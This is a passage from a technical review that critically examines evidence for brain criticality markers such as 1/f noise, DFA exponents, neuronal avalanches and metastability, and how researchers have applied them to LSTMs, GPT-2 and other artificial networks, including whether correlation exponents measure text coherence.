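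This explanation involves no long memory. A range of 1 to 40 Hz covers waves that last between 25 ms and one second, and a current with a memory of 10 ms is enough to produce a steep slope there. Recordings from the surface of the human cortex also have a bend, or "knee", which implies a characteristic time scale. Miller, Sorensen and colleagues (2009) found it below a power law that runs from 80 to 500 Hz, in *Power-Law Scaling in the Brain Surface Electric Potential*. A steep EEG slope is therefore not evidence of long-range correlation.

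### Slow fluctuations under anaesthesia

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which follows neural activity with a delay of seconds, so fMRI is suited to slower fluctuations. In *Large-scale signatures of unconsciousness are consistent with a departure from critical dynamics*, Tagliazucchi, Chialvo and colleagues (2015) scanned 20 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia. They excluded eight who had moved their heads too much. For the other 12, they applied DFA to the signal at every point in the brain across 150 successive scans.

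In grey matter, H was above 0.65, while in a container of water it was about 0.5. When the volunteers lost consciousness, H fell in the thalamus and parts of the frontal cortex. Light sedation had no significant effect, which suggests that the drop is linked to unconsciousness and not simply to the presence of the drug.

The evidence for long memory is weaker. The DFA windows ran from 10 to 30 scans, less than half a decade, and the correlation between one scan and the next changed similarly to H. Weaker short-range correlation could explain both changes. The water scans show that the scanner and the method don't create a high H by themselves, but water lacks the slow blood-flow response that adds short-range correlation in the brain. The safest reading is that activity in these regions fluctuates faster under anaesthesia.

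For EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, researchers usually apply DFA to the amplitude of a rhythm. They filter the signal to a band such as 10 to 20 Hz, track the amplitude of the waves and measure how its fluctuations grow with window size. *May the 4C's be with you* describes such correlations as arguably the first evidence of criticality in the brain. But the studies of anaesthesia reviewed in *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* (Zimmern, 2020) contradict one another.

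Under propofol, the spectral exponent β of EEG rises while the Hurst exponent H of fMRI falls. The relation β = 2H − 1 means that the two exponents rise and fall together only when both are measured on the same signal over the same range of time scales. Here, the EEG exponent describes waves shorter than a second, while the fMRI exponent describes fluctuations over tens of seconds. A brain state can therefore be called "closer to 1/f" only with respect to a particular signal and frequency range.

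### Avalanches and the branching ratio

A neuronal avalanche is a burst of activity with silence before and after it. John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz introduced the measure in 2003 using slices of rat cortex on a grid of 60 electrodes. Chialvo's *Critical brain networks* describes the main dataset as seven cultures, with 70 hours of recording and about 58,000 avalanches per hour.

*Scaling properties of neuronal avalanches are consistent with critical dynamics* (Plenz and Chialvo, 2009) describes the procedure for measuring avalanches. An electrode counts as active when its voltage dips more than three standard deviations below the noise. The researchers divide time into bins of 3 to 6 ms, and an avalanche is an unbroken run of bins that each have at least one active electrode. If the numbers of active electrodes in successive bins are 0, 1, 3, 2 and 0, the avalanche has a duration of 3 bins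 and a size of 6.

The frequency of avalanches falls roughly as their size to the power −3/2 and as their duration to the power −2. Avalanches of size 50 are about 32 times rarer than those of size 5. The branching ratio, which is the average number of electrodes active in the next bin for each one active now, was close to 1.

In a branching process, each active neuron activates a random number of others, and the process is critical when the average number, the branching ratio, is 1. After 20 steps, one active neuron leads to an average of 0.12 active neurons if the ratio is 0.9, and 6.7 if it is 1.1. At a ratio of 1, the average stays constant, although most avalanches end quickly and a few become very large.

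The exponent of 3/2 follows from the random walk described at the start of this report. An avalanche can be modelled as a queue of active neurons. Each step removes one neuron from the queue and adds the neurons it activates. The avalanche ends when the queue is empty, and its size is the number of steps. If each neuron activates one other on average, the length of the queue is an unbiased random walk, so avalanche sizes have the same exponent as the walk's return times. With a branching ratio below 1, the walk drifts downwards and large avalanches become exponentially rare.

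The measured exponent also depends on the bin width. Wider bins join separate bursts, which makes large avalanches more common and lowers the exponent. Plenz and Chialvo set the width for each culture from the average interval between events, and at that width the exponent is near 3/2. This convention is reasonable, but it makes the agreement with theory less impressive.

### Metastability

Metastability here means that brain regions repeatedly fall into step and drift apart again. Researchers filter the signal from each of N regions to a narrow band, find its phase θ (its position in the cycle) at each moment, and calculate the Kuramoto order parameter:

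R(t) = | (1/N) Σ exp(iθⱼ(t)) |.

R is 1 when all regions are in phase and close to 0 when their phases are spread evenly. Metastability is the standard deviation of R over time, so it is low under both permanent synchrony and permanent disorder.

Even for unrelated signals with independent random phases, the standard deviation of R is about 0.46/√N, where N is the number of regions. That is 0.15 for 10 regions and 0.05 for 100. Comparisons need the same number of regions and a control with independent phases.

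Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2025), in *Metastable dynamics emerge from local excitatory–inhibitory homeostasis in the cortex at rest*, simulated the human cortex and found that mechanisms balancing excitation and inhibition raised metastability, while regulation of the neurons' own excitability kept overall synchrony moderate. In a related measurement, Tagliazucchi and colleagues found that connection strength within a frontal network, estimated from correlations in short time windows, varied less over time when their volunteers were unconscious.

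### The critical-brain hypothesis

According to the critical-brain hypothesis, the working brain stays near a boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads through the whole network. Chialvo traces the idea to Alan Turing and the physicist Per Bak. The idea is appealing because a network near such a boundary responds strongly to weak inputs and can pass signals over long distances.

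Plenz and Chialvo accepted that the distributions of avalanche size and duration don't prove criticality, and they looked for further signs. Slowly tilting some cultures back and forth changed the rate of activity about fivefold, but the size exponent was −1.54, close to the −1.52 in undisturbed cultures. Avalanches also clustered in time, as earthquakes do. Around any given avalanche, the probability of another was inversely proportional to the time between them, for up to about a second.

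Results from living animals are less consistent. *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings* found no clear power laws in the firing of neurons in cats, monkeys and people during wakefulness, deep sleep or REM sleep. *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches* supports power laws over 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude, but in local field potentials (the summed voltage around an electrode) rather than neuron firing. Quanta Magazine (2019) reports on a comparison in which awake mice spent most of their time away from the proposed critical point, unlike anaesthetised rats. Tagliazucchi and colleagues concluded the opposite about people, although Mauro Copelli, one of the researchers on the comparison, suggested that the mice may have slept badly.

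*Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* (Hengen and Shew, 2025) makes the broadest case for the criticality hypothesis. It analyses 143 datasets from papers published between 2003 and 2024 and attributes a long-standing controversy to one methodological choice that has no bearing on the underlying dynamics. The length of the time bins clearly matters. Of 23 attempts to find criticality in single-neuron recordings from awake animals, ten were positive, all using bins longer than about 10 ms.

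Short bins could well hide slow collective activity. But long bins emphasise slow fluctuations that many neurons share, and these can produce the same statistics without criticality. If so, finding those statistics in more datasets can't settle the question. In November 2026, Erdi and Ribeiro still called the criticality hypothesis "influential, yet continuously debated" in *Exploring the role of criticality in neural systems*.

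### Why fitted models end up near a critical point

Some of the evidence comes from models fitted to recordings. In *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons*, Carcamo and Lynn (2026) used 146 recordings from mice, most with between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. For each recording, they calculated the average activity and the strength of correlations χ, which has the same formula as the integrated correlation used for generated text, and then found the simplest magnet model that matched both values. The model has two parameters, an external field h that pushes neurons towards silence or activity, and the strength λ with which every neuron influences every other.

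Correlation strengths differed almost a hundredfold between the recordings, yet all the fitted models lay close to the critical line, where h is 0 and λ is at least 1. Near that line, a tiny change in h causes a large change in activity, so very different recordings give almost the same parameters. Adding neurons strengthens this effect and brings h even closer to 0. With an average activity of −0.9 (on a scale from −1, all silent, to 1, all active) and χ = 10, the approximate formula gives h = −0.0032 for 1,000 neurons and −0.00045 for 10,000.

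Carcamo and Lynn conclude that models can be critical without fine-tuning. That makes a fitted model near a critical point weak evidence that the brain has tuned itself to one. The transition they find is also first-order, meaning a sudden jump, whereas a magnet's critical point, where its power laws appear, is a continuous transition.

### Avalanches from independent neurons

Touboul and Destexhe obtained power-law avalanches from non-interacting units that share only a time-varying firing rate.

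Suppose 100 neurons each fire with probability p in every bin, independently of one another. A bin is silent with probability x = (1 − p)^100, and an avalanche lasts until the next silent bin. For a fixed p, long avalanches are exponentially rare, and the average duration is 1/x:

| Firing probability p | Probability of a silent bin x | Average duration in bins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 21 |
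| 5% | 0.59% | 169 |

Now let p drift slowly, perhaps because the animal becomes more or less alert. A fivefold change in p changes the average duration more than sixtyfold, so a long recording mixes exponentials with very different time scales. Touboul and Destexhe calculated the result for a very large number of neurons and a slowly changing rate. The probability of an avalanche that lasts d bins is proportional to

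∫ x(1 − x)^d dx = 1 / ((d + 1)(d + 2)), with x running from 0 to 1.

When independent neurons share a randomly fluctuating firing rate, the durations of long avalanches follow a power law with exponent 2, as in a critical branching process. This exponent hardly depends on how the rate is distributed. In a simulation of 2,000 such neurons, the exponents were 1.47 for avalanche size and 1.9 for duration. Simulated local field potentials were also ambiguous, because synchronous networks, asynchronous networks and independent units all produced similar power laws.

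### The exponent relation and latent variables

Defenders of the hypothesis replied with a stricter test. If sizes have exponent a and durations have exponent b, the average size of an avalanche at a critical point should grow as its duration to the power (b − 1)/(a − 1). Keith Hengen called this relation "the only true signature of criticality" in WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019). The simulations by Touboul and Destexhe fail the test, but a model with more latent variables passes it:

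| Source of avalanches | Size exponent a | Duration exponent b | Predicted growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Touboul and Destexhe, network | 1.42 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.50 |
| Touboul and Destexhe, independent neurons | 1.47 | 1.9 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| Independent neurons, five slow latent variables | 1.89 | 2.11 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

The model in the last row comes from *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman, 2020). Each latent variable drifts slowly and at random. The neurons have no connections to one another. Each neuron responds to every variable with its own random strength, positive or negative, so at any moment some groups of neurons are more active than usual and others less.

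Morrell and colleagues originally designed the model to explain recordings from the mouse hippocampus. In those data, researchers had repeatedly merged the most strongly correlated neurons and found that several statistics changed as power laws of the size of the merged groups. The model reproduced these power laws without exact tuning, but it needed at least five latent variables, and their strength had to be between 0.9 and 1.2, out of a tested range of 0.8 to 1.5. Another parameter made no difference between 2.8 and 6.6.

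A single latent variable is enough to produce power-law avalanches if it changes slowly, over roughly 10,000 bins or more (30 seconds with 3 ms bins). The growth exponents in these simulations are mostly between 1.1 and 1.3, as in many animal recordings. The exponent for a critical branching process is 2, so the model without interactions fits those recordings better on this measure.

The exponent relation is also a fairly undemanding test. If an avalanche's size depends closely on its duration and both have power-law distributions, the relation follows from a change of variables, whatever produced the avalanches.

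None of this rules out a critical brain. The latent variables might come from the senses or changes in alertness, but the network's own interactions could also generate them. Some evidence also points to active regulation. When Hengen's group deprived rats of vision in one eye, the scaling in the visual cortex disappeared and later returned. A critical network that retunes itself would behave this way, but so might neurons that adjust their sensitivity to a weaker shared input.

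The latent-variable explanation applies to any large set of units that respond to the same slowly changing input, whether or not they are neurons. One direct test is to hold that input fixed. Independent units would then produce only exponentially distributed avalanches, while a critical network would keep its power laws. Holding the input fixed is very hard in a living brain, because an experimenter can repeat a stimulus but can't control alertness and every other internal state.

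## Brain markers applied to artificial networks

Researchers have looked for all four brain markers in artificial networks, mostly in small or older ones. An experimenter can record every unit in these networks, choose every input and repeat a run exactly, but the published experiments only partly use these advantages. Ordinary short memory or the measuring method can explain most of their results.

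### 1/f noise in a network that reads film reviews

Chong and Feng trained LSTMs to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The network receives words one at a time, as vectors of eight numbers, and classifies the review after the last word. They took test reviews of at least 500 words, cut them to 500, summed the outputs of all the LSTM's cells at each word and applied DFA to the sum. For one network with eight cells, β averaged 0.833 ± 0.132 across reviews. The same procedure on the word vectors gave 0.002 ± 0.116, which is white noise, so they concluded that the 1/f noise arises inside the network.

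But any leaky memory turns white noise into a slower signal. For example, the short-memory series with coefficient 0.8 has a true β of 0, but its expected DFA-1 slope in windows of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps is about 0.95, which gives a β of 0.90 under the formula β = 2α − 1. Adding a 160-step window lowers the slope to 0.87 and β to 0.74. The LSTM's β of 0.833 lies between these two estimates, so a memory that loses 99% of its content within 21 words could produce it in a 500-word review.

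A single leak would give a curved plot, though. In the example, the slope falls from 1.13 between windows of 10 and 20 to 0.64 between windows of 80 and 160. An LSTM's cells can forget at many different rates, which gives a straighter line. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured a related signal and found a straight line over a roughly hundredfold range of window sizes in trained networks, but a bend early in training. So training seems to lengthen the memory and spread it over several time scales. The task requires a long memory because the verdict depends only on the network's state after the last word, which must still reflect what the network read much earlier.

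The white-noise result for the input is also weaker than it looks, because the sum of a word vector's eight components is an arbitrary number that can easily miss slow changes in content, such as a move from plot summary to opinion. Running the trained network on shuffled reviews would help, since shuffling would remove any effect of word order but keep the effect of the leak.

Chong and Feng see their results as support for the idea that 1/f noise is a signature of optimal learning. However, β fell as the networks grew, and at 128 cells the signal was close to white noise. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 88.95% with 8 cells to 88.24% with 128, so a network can do this task well without 1/f noise in its summed output. Chong and Feng attribute the fall in β to "dead" cells, which show little or no activity in the larger networks. But a cell that doesn't fluctuate only adds a constant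 to the sum, and DFA removes constants, so the active cells must have changed too, or their slow fluctuations must have cancelled out.

They also compare the LSTM with brain recordings, citing an average β of 1.33 in EEG, which records the brain's surface, and 0.84 in fMRI, which records its whole volume. They see a similar split in the LSTM, where the signals that carry the output have a higher β than the gates that regulate it. A simpler explanation for the LSTM's split is that the gates respond directly to the current word, whereas the output comes from a stored value that can change slowly. EEG and fMRI also cover very different time scales, so the difference between their exponents is a poor guide to the difference between surface and volume.

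### An EEG index applied to GPT-2

Ugail and Howard applied two of the markers to a transformer, GPT-2-medium, which has 24 layers. The model generated 256 tokens after each prompt, 15 times in each of five conditions:

- reasoning prompts, such as a request to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even
- prompts to repeat a word or phrase
- reasoning prompts with the sampling temperature raised from 1 to 2.5
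- reasoning prompts after the removal of 12 of the 16 attention heads (the parts that gather information from earlier tokens) in each of the last four layers
- reasoning prompts after the addition of random noise to the weights of those four layers

At each token, they recorded 32 of the 1,024 activation components in each of layers 1, 4, 7 and 10, which gave 128 channels. They estimated H with DFA and averaged it over the channels. To measure metastability, they filtered each channel to keep only waves with periods of about 7 to 20 tokens, then calculated how much the synchrony between channels varied over time.

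The composite index combines these two numbers. First, a bell-shaped function rewards values of H near an "optimum" of 0.7:

H_eff = exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2 · 0.15²)).

This value is 1 when H is 0.7 and falls as H moves away from 0.7 in either direction. The index is the average of H_eff and metastability, each expressed as the number of standard deviations above or below its mean across all 75 runs.

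| Condition | H | Metastability | Index (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |
| High temperature | 0.691 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Heads removed | 0.722 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |

Ugail and Howard interpret the high index for reasoning prompts as a sign of more coordinated activity over time. They compare the difference between reasoning and repetition or noise to the difference between wakefulness and unconsciousness.

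### Where the optimum of 0.7 comes from

Ugail and Howard (2025) introduced the index in a study of brain states, *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability*. That version had a third component, the coupling between slow and fast brain rhythms. The GPT-2 version omits it because 256 tokens are too few to estimate it reliably.

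The value of 0.7 is supposed to be typical of waking EEG, but in the 2025 study's simulated EEG, H is 0.386 for wakefulness, 0.808 for a state like deep sleep and 0.807 for anaesthesia. The published values of H_eff imply that the optimum was about 0.36, with a width of 0.12. With those settings, GPT-2's average H would give an H_eff of about 0.01 for reasoning and 0.03 for repetition, so repetition would score higher. The GPT-2 study cites a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the waking brain, but its source is the propofol experiment by Tagliazucchi and colleagues, which used fMRI.

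Even if EEG gave a reliable value, it might not be the best one for a series of tokens. Ugail and Howard describe 0.7 as a heuristic, chosen because nobody has calibrated the index for transformers.

*Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (La Quang, Ugail and colleagues, 2026) applies the index to nine image classifiers, using training epochs (passes through the training data) as time, and its results depend heavily on the chosen optimum. With an optimum of 0.7, networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of image, had an average H_eff of 0.79, while those trained on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, had 0.02. With an optimum of 0.5, the order reversed, with averages of 0.28 for CIFAR-10 and 0.52 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 runs were also shorter, at 25 to 38 epochs compared with 55 to 58 for CIFAR-100. DFA is unreliable on series this short, and the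 difference in length could account for some of the difference in H.

### What the GPT-2 numbers can support

The H values for GPT-2 come from windows of 4 to 32 tokens, where even white noise has an expected slope of 0.56. The expected slope is about 0.67 for a short-memory series with a coefficient of 0.2 and about 0.72 for one with a coefficient of 0.28. Activations that keep 20% of their value from one token to the next in one case and 28% in the other could therefore explain the entire difference between repetition and reasoning. Such series lose 99% of their correlation within three or four tokens, so these exponents are not evidence of long-range correlation.

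The metastability values are even less informative. For 128 channels with independent random phases, the expected value is 0.46/√128, or 0.041. All five conditions have values between 0.039 and 0.041, so the channels show no sign of moving in and out of synchrony more than unrelated signals would. The filter gives every channel a phase, even one that doesn't oscillate, because noise filtered to a narrow band looks like a wave. It also removes the most obvious rhythm in the repetition condition, since a word that recurs every token or two has too short a period to pass through.

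The differences in metastability between conditions are probably noise as well. With this filter, 256 tokens contain only about 26 independent values of the synchrony, so the average of 15 runs has a standard error of roughly 0.0016. A difference of 0.002 between two conditions could therefore easily arise by chance. The index can make such a tiny difference look large when the spread between runs is small, because it measures each difference relative to that spread.

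The statistical tests don't match the table of results. A Welch t-test divides the difference between two means by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the comparison of reasoning with repetition, the published means and errors give t = 0.986/√(0.077² + 0.098²) = 7.9, but the reported value is 2.48.

| Comparison with reasoning | Reported t | t implied by the means and errors |
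|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 4.98 | 6.1 |
| Repetition | 2.48 | 7.9 |
| Heads removed | 1.66 | 2.1 |
| Weight noise | 1.60 | 2.0 |

Only the comparison with high temperature remained significant after Ugail and Howard corrected for multiple tests. But if the table of means is right, the contrast with repetition is the strongest of the four. The overall test doesn't match the table either. The reported F is 3.75, but the table implies 22.6, which would mean that the condition explains 56% of the variance in the index rather than the reported 18%. The test results and the table can't both be right, and the paper alone doesn't show which is wrong.

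A more basic limitation of the damage experiments is that the damage was in layers 20 to 23, but the recordings come from layers 1 to 10. Since each layer receives information only from the layers below it, the damage can't change the recorded activations on a given text. It can only change which tokens the model picks next, as Ugail and Howard acknowledge. In layers 1 and 4 alone, the index was higher with heads removed (0.444) than in the intact model (0.196).

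In all five conditions, anyone who saved the generated texts and ran them through an intact GPT-2 would get the same activations in layers 1 to 10. The study therefore compares five kinds of text, as the lower half of GPT-2 represents them, rather than five ways the network can operate. To find out what the network adds, one could calculate the same index from the token vectors at layer 0.

It is also unclear how much reasoning the "reasoning" texts contain, since GPT-2-medium is small and has no instruction tuning. The conditions differ in vocabulary, predictability and rhythm, any of which could affect the index. Ugail and Howard recommend controls that match the unpredictability of the output.

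### Avalanches in small LSTMs

Ren and Feng looked for avalanches in LSTMs that classify film reviews. They trained 28 networks at each of nine sizes, from 8 to 128 hidden units. A unit counts as active at a word if its output is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its average over the review. They defined avalanches the same way as in brain recordings, but with words in place of time bins.

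In trained networks with eight units, avalanche sizes followed a power law up to a cut-off, at thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations. The exponent changed substantially with the threshold, whereas a critical branching process should give 3/2 at any threshold. In networks with 16 or more units, avalanche sizes didn't follow a power law early in training or when the networks performed best. Ren and Feng conclude that small networks come close to criticality and larger ones stay subcritical.

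The definition of an avalanche could produce much of this difference. An avalanche ends only when every unit is inactive, and that becomes rare as the number of units grows. If units were independent and normally distributed, each would exceed a threshold of 1.5 about 13% of the time:

| Hidden units | Chance that all are inactive at a given word |
|---|---|
| 8 | 32% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 1% |
| 128 | about 1 in 100 million |

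With 128 such units, a whole review would be a single avalanche. Real units are correlated, which makes silent words more common, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. A fair comparison would set the threshold so that networks of every size have the same share of silent words.

The branching parameter m is better evidence of a difference between large and small networks, because Ren and Feng got similar results for it without any threshold. They estimated m from how quickly the correlation of total activity falls over the first 10 words, assuming that it decays as m^τ, where τ is the number of words. Their estimate was about 0.9 in the smallest networks and lower in larger ones. With m at 0.9, 99% of the correlation is gone after 44 words.

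This shows that the small networks have a longer memory, but it doesn't show that their units activate one another as neurons in an avalanche do. A leaky memory with a coefficient of 0.9 would give the same estimate. Every new word also changes the network's activity, so Ren and Feng had to extend the usual branching model with an external input that can vary from word to word.

A single branching process with m of 0.9 can't produce 1/f noise over long distances. Ren and Feng therefore propose that each review has its own m, so that the average correlation is

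C(τ) = ∫ W(m) m^τ dm,

where W(m) is the share of reviews with a given m. With the right spread of values, this integral follows a power law τ^(−γ) up to a cut-off, and avalanche sizes follow one with exponent 3/2 + γ. A β of 0.8, for example, means that γ is 0.2 and the avalanche exponent should be 1.7.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't require a critical point. If it is right, each review is subcritical, and the power laws appear only in the average over 15,000 reviews. Averaging documents with different correlation lengths has the same effect, and independent neurons with a drifting firing rate produce power-law avalanches by a similar mechanism. Checking whether the power laws disappear within individual reviews would test the explanation.

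### Layers in place of time

Some studies of transformers treat depth as time, with each layer as one step. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed activations through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of a text. When they moved the activations away from their usual path in an early layer, later layers tended to pull them back towards it.

*Infrared Organization and Critical Cognitive Field Formation in Transformer Dynamics* (Chae, 2026) claims that Pythia models have near-critical long memory. The main measurement is a matrix that describes how small changes to one layer's activations affect the next layer's, for the first eight tokens of a prompt. In the model with 410 million parameters, this matrix has 8,192 eigenvalues. A change whose eigenvalue has size |ζ| decays at a rate λ = −ln|ζ| per step, so sizes just below 1 mean slow decay. The density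 of slow rates follows roughly λ^(−0.1), and Chae derives from this that memory fades almost as 1/t.

In that formula, t counts repeated applications of the same transformation. A transformer applies each layer only once per token, and Chae acknowledges that no explicit loop connects the layers. The architecture also favours slow modes, because each layer adds its output to its input. If a layer makes only small changes, most eigenvalues will be close to 1. None of this concerns how activations change from one token to the next, so it can't explain long-range correlations along a text.

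### A transition in untrained networks

The strongest case for criticality in artificial networks also treats depth as time. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2025) studies untrained networks with random weights. The control parameter is the variance of the weights, σ². For a weak signal and no biases (constant terms added to each unit's input), each layer multiplies the signal's variance by about σ². At σ² = 0.95, about two ten-millionths of the variance remains after 300 layers. Above σ² = 1, the variance grows until the units saturate. The transition at σ² = 1 follows from theory for infinitely wide networks, so the claim of criticality doesn't depend on finding a power law first.

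The duration of an avalanche in these networks is the number of layers over which the signal stays stronger than it was at the input. With 3,000 layers and σ² close to 1, avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations did so over more than two. Extrapolated to very wide networks, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. The average size grew as the duration to the power 1.53, close to the 1.59 that the exponent relation predicts for the widest network tested.

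A random walk would give nearly the same exponents. Its excursions above the starting level have exponents of 4/3 for area and 3/2 for duration, and the area grows as the duration to the power 3/2. Near σ² = 1, the signal's strength goes up and down by small random amounts from layer to layer, which probably explains the similarity. The exponents therefore add little to the evidence for a transition that the theory and the control parameter already provide.

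Ghavasieh and colleagues also connect the transition to learning. They trained 300-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting from different values of σ². Training began to work at about the value where the signal's strength was most sensitive to σ². As they increased the variance of the biases, these two values moved together, with a correlation of 0.98. Biases and strong inputs remove the exact critical point, so they call the networks "quasi-critical", a term they also apply to brains.

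This result is useful for deciding how to start training a very deep network, but it provides little evidence about trained language models. Ghavasieh and colleagues don't generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because tasks introduce their own scales. They tested simple layered networks and ResNets, a type of image classifier, but no transformers.

### Which markers carry over

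In brain research, the markers describe activity that unfolds in physical time, continues without a stimulus, circulates through recurrent connections and changes with drugs or sleep. A transformer has only partial counterparts to these properties.

Tokens are the most natural unit of time for a language model. They have an order but no duration, so a frequency per token can't be converted to hertz. Time can also be measured in layers or training epochs, but a result along one of these axes doesn't apply to the others. For example, the 1/t memory in Pythia and the 1/f noise in LSTMs are different phenomena.

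A transformer has no spontaneous activity, because it computes nothing until it receives a token. The closest counterpart is text generation, in which the model supplies its own input. Generation also creates the model's only loop, which passes a single token back to the first layer. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, that token carries at most 17 bits. The model can also read what it computed at earlier positions but can't change it. An LSTM feeds its whole state back at every step, so it is more comparable to a brain in this respect.

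Weight variance is the control parameter before training. Sampling temperature is the control parameter during generation, although the evidence for a phase transition there is mixed. Nobody has identified a comparable parameter for a trained model reading a fixed text, where sampling temperature has no effect.

The input text is the most important alternative explanation. All the units in a language model respond to the same slowly changing input, and unconnected neurons that share such an input can appear critical. This input is easy to control, unlike a living brain's, because an experimenter can supply random tokens, shuffled text or the same text to two different networks. That control is also the best argument for continuing the work. Chong and Feng propose artificial networks as a way to study where 1/f noise comes from, and such a study needs a controlled input.

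| Marker | Result | Likely explanation | Does the brain interpretation carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral slope | β near 0.8 in LSTMs with eight cells | Memories that leak at several rates | No, since a network without inhibitory currents has no such balance to measure |
| DFA exponent | 0.67 to 0.72 in GPT-2 | A memory of a few tokens, seen in short windows | Only as a measure of persistence, and only with longer windows |
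| Avalanches along a text | Power law in LSTMs with eight units | Thresholds and a mixture of different reviews | Not on present evidence |
| Avalanches across layers | Power laws in untrained networks | Signal strength that varies randomly near a transition | In part, with depth in place of time |
| Metastability | 0.039 to 0.041 in GPT-2 | Channels with unrelated phases | Not on present evidence |

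The branching parameter may be the most useful of these measures if we treat it simply as a rate of forgetting. Ren and Feng suggest using it to compare LSTMs with transformers and newer architectures. None of the networks would need to be critical for this comparison. Including transformers would require running every model on the same texts and estimating the parameter separately for the input, because persistence in a transformer's activity can come entirely from persistence in the text.

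### What the researchers say about consciousness

None of these studies claims that an artificial network is conscious. Ugail and Howard say that their index doesn't measure consciousness or subjective experience in artificial systems, and that their results don't justify claims about what machines experience. La Quang and colleagues write that using terms borrowed from consciousness research doesn't imply that brains and artificial networks share a mechanism.

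Ugail and Howard go further in their earlier paper on brain states, where they describe the index as tracking features of brain activity associated with conscious processing, without measuring consciousness directly, and suggest it could have uses in artificial systems. Most of their evidence comes from nine kinds of simulated EEG, which they designed to differ in the properties the index measures. The real EEG comes from one healthy person over one night, with fifteen 12-second segments each of wakefulness, REM sleep and a stage of non-REM sleep.

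## What the statistics say about long-context coherence

Long-range correlation and coherence both concern how distant parts of a text fit together, so it is tempting to use one as a measure of the other. Checking whether this works requires a definition of coherence that readers can test without computing any correlations. Four aspects seem testable:

| Aspect of coherence | A possible test | Effect of a failure on a correlation exponent |
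|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts | Ask the same question about different chapters and compare the answers | Almost none |
| Sustained topic | Readers mark where the subject changes without reason | Some, because topical words stop clustering |
| Resolved references | Readers say who each "she" or "the letter" refers to | Almost none |
| Plot | Readers list events that the text sets up and then forgets | Little, unless the vocabulary changes too |

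A single wrong word can ruin the plot of a detective novel if it names the wrong murderer in the last chapter. In a novel of 100,000 words, that word belongs to at most two of the roughly 100,000 pairs at any given lag, so changing it barely affects the autocorrelation.

Exponents don't rank books by coherence either. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, applied DFA to the word ranks of 28 books. The exponent was 0.64 for *Pride and Prejudice*, 0.84 for *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and 0.78 for *Ulysses*, which few readers would call more coherent than *Pride and Prejudice*.

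### Correlations without meaning

A text can even have the exponent of a real book and no meaning at all. *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* gives a procedure for making one:

1. Replace every word of the book with its frequency rank and measure the DFA exponent of the ranks.
2. Generate fractional Gaussian noise of the same length. This is a series of normally distributed random numbers with long-range correlations of a chosen strength.
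3. Sort the numbers. Assign the book's most common word to the lowest numbers, using it as often as the book does, then the second most common word to the next lowest, and so on.
4. Put the numbers back in their original order and read off the words.
5. Measure the DFA exponent of the result. Turning numbers into words usually weakens the correlations, so adjust the noise and repeat until the exponent matches the book's.

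Suppose a text has six words, with "the" three times, "whale" twice and "sea" once, and the noise is 0.4, −1.2, −0.3, 1.5, 0.9, −0.8. The three lowest numbers become "the", the next two become "whale" and the highest becomes "sea". Keeping the noise in its original order gives "whale the the sea whale the".

A surrogate of *On the Origin of Species* generated using noise with an exponent of 0.80 has an exponent of 0.77, the same as the book. The surrogate uses each word exactly as often as Darwin did but has no grammar or argument, so a text can have a realistic exponent without being coherent.

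Frequency ranks are arguably a poor way to encode a text, and a series based on meaning does distinguish the surrogate from the original. Degli Esposti and Montemurro removed very common and very rare words, replaced the rest with GloVe vectors and found the 20 directions along which each book's vectors vary most. In *War and Peace*, one of these directions runs from personal words such as "feel" to military words such as "regiment". They marked the 5% of words that lay furthest along each direction and divided the standard deviation of the gaps between marked words by the mean gap. Words scattered at random would give a ratio of 0.97.

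| Version of the text | Unevenness of gaps, 28 books | Autocorrelation at lag 1, 28 books | DFA exponent, *Great Expectations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.22 | 0.099 | 0.63 |
| Surrogate | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled words | 0.97 | 0.000 | 0.50 |

The gaps were more uneven in the original than in the surrogate for every book and every direction. The surrogate doesn't reproduce this unevenness because words of similar frequency don't necessarily have similar meanings. In *War and Peace*, "squadron" occurs 64 times and "walked" 70 times, so the surrogate tends to put them in the same passages, while it tends to put "regiment", which occurs 227 times, in other passages.

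Removing the common words also weakened rank correlations more in the surrogate than in most originals, which could have made the comparison unfair. Degli Esposti and Montemurro therefore built a second surrogate that matched the exponent after the removal. It recovered only 2.4% of the extra unevenness.

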